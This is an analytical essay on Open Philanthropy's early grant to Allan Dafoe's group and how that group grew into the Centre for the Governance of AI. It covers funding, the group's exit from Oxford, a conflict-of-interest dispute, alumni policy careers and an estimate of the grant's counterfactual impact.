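The first four grants total about $1.26 million, and the Yale gifts make up slightly less than a quarter of that. The Yale gifts were a smaller share of the group's overall resources in these years, because FHI also housed GovAI and provided operations staff. GovAI did not report how much of the £13.3 million it received. Open Philanthropy remained its most important supporter, and in its 2019 annual report GovAI thanked several funders but "especially" the Open Philanthropy Project.

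### Growth at Oxford and the exit in 2021

GovAI grew at Oxford to seven core researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020, with a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. In 2019 it started a fellowship to bring new people into the field, which had struggled to find researchers two years earlier. It received more than 250 applications for five places in a summer programme.

Its research also became more varied. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse left out structural risks, in which competition or a shift in power leads sensible people to make dangerous choices. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share much of their profits if they captured an extremely large part of the world economy.

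By 2020 Dafoe was also working closely with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Six of his seven co-authors on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper about how to build AI systems that can cooperate and help people cooperate, worked there. DeepMind then offered him a senior position. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* (2021), Oxford did not allow him to hold both appointments, and GovAI could not remain a centre of the university without him. GovAI's staff decided to leave Oxford and set up an independent organisation.

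Dafoe's new job determined when GovAI left Oxford, but its leaders had already considered forming a nonprofit because it would have much lower administrative costs and more freedom to try new activities. Most of GovAI's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway.

GovAI stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI. The Centre for Effective Altruism handled GovAI's money while it became an independent charity. Garfinkel became acting director, and Dafoe took the title of president while leading DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance.

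### The conflict-of-interest dispute

When GovAI announced its plans on a forum for effective altruists, Dafoe was going to co-lead the new organisation. One reader objected that this created a severe conflict of interest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind, and AI regulation can affect Alphabet's share price. A DeepMind employee who helped run GovAI would have a reason to influence its work on regulation, including what it chose not to study.

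The reader first claimed that Alphabet had a legal duty to maximise its share price, but later withdrew the claim as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong. The objection does not depend on that claim, because Dafoe's employer still had a large financial interest in the rules that GovAI studied.

GovAI replied that it would continue its research on regulation, and that its policy work had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet decided on its conflict-of-interest rules, but expected people with a clear conflict to withdraw from decisions. For instance, if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsibly they behaved, anyone from those companies would take no part. It also wanted a board without a majority from industry, government or academia.

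Recusal works when there is a particular decision to stay out of. It does much less to limit influence over the choice of research topics, which usually comes out of many informal conversations. GovAI's record of rarely taking sides did little to reassure the reader, who also worried about what GovAI might avoid saying.

By the time of the relaunch, GovAI had reduced Dafoe's formal role. As president he advised the organisation and worked on research projects, while GovAI described Garfinkel as its leader. GovAI did not say whether the objection was related to the change. A later version of its policy gave Garfinkel the final say on most decisions and asked people with strong conflicts not even to offer an opinion. Dafoe still chaired the advisory board.

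The policy also covered donations. After the relaunch, GovAI stated that it did "not currently accept funding from private companies". The same reader welcomed this but wanted a permanent ban, arguing that even the hope of future money from a company could affect an organisation's judgement. GovAI kept the word "currently" in the later version but added that it would refuse any donation that might compromise its independence. The reader also asked about a little-known donor GovAI had named in its annual report for 2021. GovAI replied that the donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry, and removed the name because the donor preferred to remain anonymous.

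The dispute was almost entirely about DeepMind, but GovAI also had close ties to Open Philanthropy, which provided most of its early funding as an independent organisation. Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra sat on the new five-person advisory board with Dafoe, Toner, Tasha McCauley and the philosopher Toby Ord. The board's advice was not yet binding, and a funder has good reasons to monitor a young organisation. Even so, a ban on corporate money could not protect GovAI from pressure to agree with Open Philanthropy.

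## What followed by 2026, and how much the grant can be credited

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021, about thirteen times the Yale grant. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before and about 40 times the Yale grant. It spent around 60% of that on staff and 20% on offices and equipment. The 20% includes the one-off cost of fitting out a new office in London, where GovAI moved from Oxford in April 2025.

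GovAI began 2025 with around 30 full-time staff and ended it with 40, including people in visiting posts. It calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization", although it left the university in 2021. It probably means legal and financial independence, since the Centre for Effective Altruism handled its money at first and GovAI's first audit covered 2024.

### Training

GovAI's largest training programme is a three-month fellowship in which each participant carries out a supervised research project. GovAI received 9,700 applications in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. It reports 74 fellows for 2025 in the director's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The higher figure is more consistent with GovAI's description of an intake of about 100 in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%. On either figure, GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200.

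About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. It is hard to know how much the fellowship contributed. People who can win a place against 200 others would have good prospects without it, and many had presumably decided on the field before they applied. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, but GovAI does not provide one. It had only just built its first full database of alumni careers.

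In July 2026, GovAI also started to support people who want to found an organisation or project in AI governance and safety. *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) offers them a year's salary and about $150,000 in seed money from partner funders. The seed money alone is about half of what Open Philanthropy gave Dafoe's whole group in 2017. The ideas GovAI suggests include a body that would quickly draft standards for AI companies and another that would place security engineers in hospitals and water systems. GovAI alumni had already founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises international talks on AI safety, and Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies.

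### Research and advice

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe wanted researchers to have advice ready for a laboratory about to build very powerful systems. By 2025, GovAI regularly advised such laboratories. Many leading AI companies had adopted safety frameworks, which set out what level of risk is unacceptable and how the company will stay below it. GovAI commented on these frameworks and studied how outsiders could check whether companies were following them. Its researchers also raised concerns about company rules that allow precautions to be relaxed when a competitor releases a model, an example of the races Dafoe had worried about, in which competitors neglect safety.

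Luca Righetti, who joined GovAI in early 2025, studied what a company's safety tests imply about the risk of a biological attack. He supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helped them plan an attack. In his model, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic:

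12,000 ÷ (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and reached similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain. A company or government could use a model like this to decide how strict its safeguards should be.

Other studies had less to do with catastrophe. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, and found little difference. If that is right, American companies are building in the Emirates for some other reason, such as subsidies. In a randomised trial, Daniel Schwarcz, GovAI's Sam Manning and colleagues found that AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks they tested. Dafoe's agenda included the economic effects of AI, but he concentrated on extreme risks, so the 2017 grant is at most distantly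 connected to these studies.

GovAI reports many meetings with officials and a growing number of requests for advice, but it says little about which decisions changed as a result. Its influence is easier to trace through individual people's careers.

### From the research group into policy

| Person | Early connection | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Co-founded the Yale group, 2016 | Left for DeepMind in 2021 |
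| Ben Garfinkel | Founding member of the Yale group | Executive director of GovAI |
| Baobao Zhang | Yale doctoral student, 2017 | Co-author of a 2025 paper on US local officials |
| Jade Leung | Oxford doctoral student, 2017 | Vice-chair of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Jeffrey Ding | Wrote the Oxford report on China, 2018 | Professor in Washington and GovAI board member |
| Markus Anderljung | Joined after the move to Oxford | Vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice |

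Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, had the most direct part in writing rules. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and the Code of Practice details how to comply. Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the part on these "systemic" risks. GovAI had employed him to work on such questions and had earlier seconded him to the UK Cabinet Office. The connection from GovAI to the Code is therefore clear, though it isn't known how much of the text he changed. The link to the Yale grant is weaker, since he joined later and many other grants had paid for GovAI by then.

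Leung has held the most senior government posts. FHI mentioned her in its autumn 2017 update as one of the junior people around its AI strategy work. By then Dafoe was already in Oxford. The British government announced what is now the AI Security Institute at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Leung became its chief technology officer and later also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and advises the government's AI Taskforce on security.

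The Cabinet Office credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute and building its technical research. This is evidence of her influence from a source outside GovAI, although governments usually praise departing advisers. The announcement does not mention GovAI. Her time there may have given her the knowledge and contacts she needed, but six years passed between the FHI update and the Bletchley summit, and an able Oxford doctoral student interested in AI policy had other ways into government.

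Dafoe has the closest connection to the grant because Open Philanthropy chose him to lead the project. He did research on cooperative AI with DeepMind staff before the company made him an offer, so at least part of his path from funded academic to company adviser is clear. His effect on DeepMind is much harder to see from outside. GovAI also lost its director and its place at Oxford because he left, though it later grew much larger than it had been there.

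Garfinkel is the strongest case of continuity. He was in the Yale group before the grant, took over GovAI from Dafoe in 2021 and still leads it. He also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a large review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

GovAI's connections with government have grown well beyond these people. In 2025, it lent staff to the UK's technology department and to the OECD, and its alumni took jobs at the AI Security Institute and in the US Senate. For autumn 2026, it planned a policy course in Washington for congressional and executive staff. This work is useful to governments, which are short of people who understand AI. It also gives a few private donors considerable influence over who advises officials and which risks those advisers consider most important. GovAI publishes much of its research and names its main funders,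 which lets others check its arguments, but people with a different view of AI may still lack the money to train their own advisers.

### The later grants

Open Philanthropy listed ten grants to GovAI up to February 2025, totaling almost $13 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* adds $2.8 million.

| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, 2020 | $450,000 |
| AI field-building | $2,537,600 |
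| Workshop on computing power | $50,532 |
| Research assistant | $19,200 |
| General support, 2023 | $3,000,000 |
| General support, 2024 | $2,500,000 |
| General support, November 2024 (two grants) | $1,000,000 |
| Field-building, February 2025 | $441,613 |
| General support, February 2025 | $2,995,207 |
| **Total to February 2025** | **$12,994,152** |
| General support, June 2025 | $2,800,000 |
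| **Total including June 2025** | **$15,794,152** |

Open Philanthropy's support for Dafoe's group and its successors comes to about $16.5 million, including the 2017 gifts to Yale and the 2018 gift to Oxford. The Yale gifts are 1.8% of that total.

The total is approximate. Good Ventures mentions further support in May 2025 without giving the amount, so the Yale share is probably a little lower. But the share could be higher, because Open Philanthropy also described the 2023 grant as $1.5 million, half the sum in its list, and noted that it had updated the amount in March 2024. If the lower figure is correct and the May support is left out, the Yale share is just under 2%. The list may be missing grants, and it stops before the second half of 2025. It also leaves out whatever part of FHI's general funding went to GovAI, and Open Philanthropy's $5.4 million for the Oxford Martin AI Governance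 Initiative, a separate organisation.

Open Philanthropy's February and June 2025 grants alone equal just over half of what GovAI spent that year, though some of the money may have been for later years. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* also records $756,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the source. All but $60,000 of that was matching money, which a donor promises on condition that others give too. Longview Philanthropy and many smaller donors also contributed.

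### Would it have happened anyway?

The Yale grant's share of the funding is a poor measure of how much credit it deserves. The credit depends on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody observed. An early grant can matter far more than its size would indicate if the group would otherwise have broken up, and far less if someone else would have paid.

The group would certainly have existed without the grant. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) dates the group's work to 2016, and Dafoe had begun his research agenda by the month the grant was awarded.

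If Open Philanthropy had turned down the Yale proposal, Dafoe would probably still have gone to Oxford, since FHI seems to have planned to hire him. FHI might have paid for the move out of the much larger sum it had received from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute was another possible source of money, since it gave Dafoe's work almost as much as the Yale grant did.

The two research assistant positions are the part of the work most likely to have depended on the grant. The Yale group relied mostly on volunteers, who can read and discuss papers in their spare time, but a research programme needs people who can work on it every day. A year without paid assistants might have delayed the early publications or led some of the group to take other jobs. Open Philanthropy never named the assistants, so there is no way to trace what they produced or where they went.

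A simple calculation shows how much a delay could matter. Suppose that the group does work worth w₁ in its first year, w₂ in its second, and so on up to wₙ. If it had started a year later and then grown in the same way, it would have done nothing in the first year, w₁ in the second and wₙ₋₁ in the last. The difference between the two totals is

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) − (0 + w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁) = wₙ.

With a permanent delay of one year, the group would therefore have lost as much work as it did in its most recent year. By the end of 2025, that loss would equal a year of GovAI's work at its current size, for which it needed $11.9 million. Avoiding it would be a very large return on $299,320, even though other donors had to pay for the additional work.

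A permanent delay is unlikely, though. Much of GovAI's later growth came from events the grant did not affect, above all the rapid progress of AI after 2017 and the attention it drew from governments and donors. A group that started a year late could have caught up. If it had done so by 2021, when GovAI became independent, the loss would have been one year of work by a group of nine core researchers, GovAI's size in 2020. Avoiding that loss is still a good result for a grant of this size. If the grant saved only a few months, the gain would be correspondingly smaller.

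The grant may also have led to later money by giving Open Philanthropy a chance to see how Dafoe worked. The 2018 gift supports this, because it continued the same project under the same investigator. The evidence is weaker for later grants. Open Philanthropy usually noted that each grant followed an earlier one, but this is standard wording and does not explain the decision. In 2020 it gave $450,000 for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. It wrote that the arguments for and against were similar to those in its past write-ups, and that the combined judgements of a committee of reviewers had set the amount. By then the reviewers could read several years of GovAI's publications, and they could have reached the same view without the Yale grant.

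On this evidence, the grant most likely brought full-time work on the subject forward by a few months to a year and made the 2018 grant easier to approve. It may also have changed almost nothing, because FHI or another funder would have stepped in at once. Its effect would be much larger only if the group would have fallen apart without it, which seems unlikely given Dafoe's commitment and FHI's interest in him. The grant may not be typical of Open Philanthropy's early grants, since it attracts attention partly because GovAI grew so much, and the other recipients of 2016 and 2017 did not necessarily do the same.

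### From jobs and papers to lower risk

Knowing exactly how the grant affected GovAI would not show how much GovAI has reduced the risks from AI. Most figures on GovAI's growth come from GovAI, which needs to attract donors and applicants. They cover money, people and publications, which are reasonable measures of field-building. The number of applications is a poor measure of quality, since it also rises when AI is in the news or when a programme adds places, as GovAI's did.

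Some of GovAI's 2025 fellows went to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where they may persuade their employers to take more care, but may also make the companies look more responsible than they are or help them compete more effectively. The EU's Code could lead companies to find dangerous abilities in their models earlier, or it could mostly produce paperwork. Both are examples of the sign uncertainty that Open Philanthropy described in 2020, meaning uncertainty about whether an effect will be good or bad.

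Dewey's case for the field was that experienced people should be available before governments urgently needed them. GovAI has done well by that standard. When Britain set up its institute in 2023, Leung had been working on AI strategy for about six years, and Anderljung had studied the regulation of advanced AI before the EU drafted its Code. It will take longer to judge whether their advice was good, because the catastrophes they hoped to prevent are rare or have never happened.
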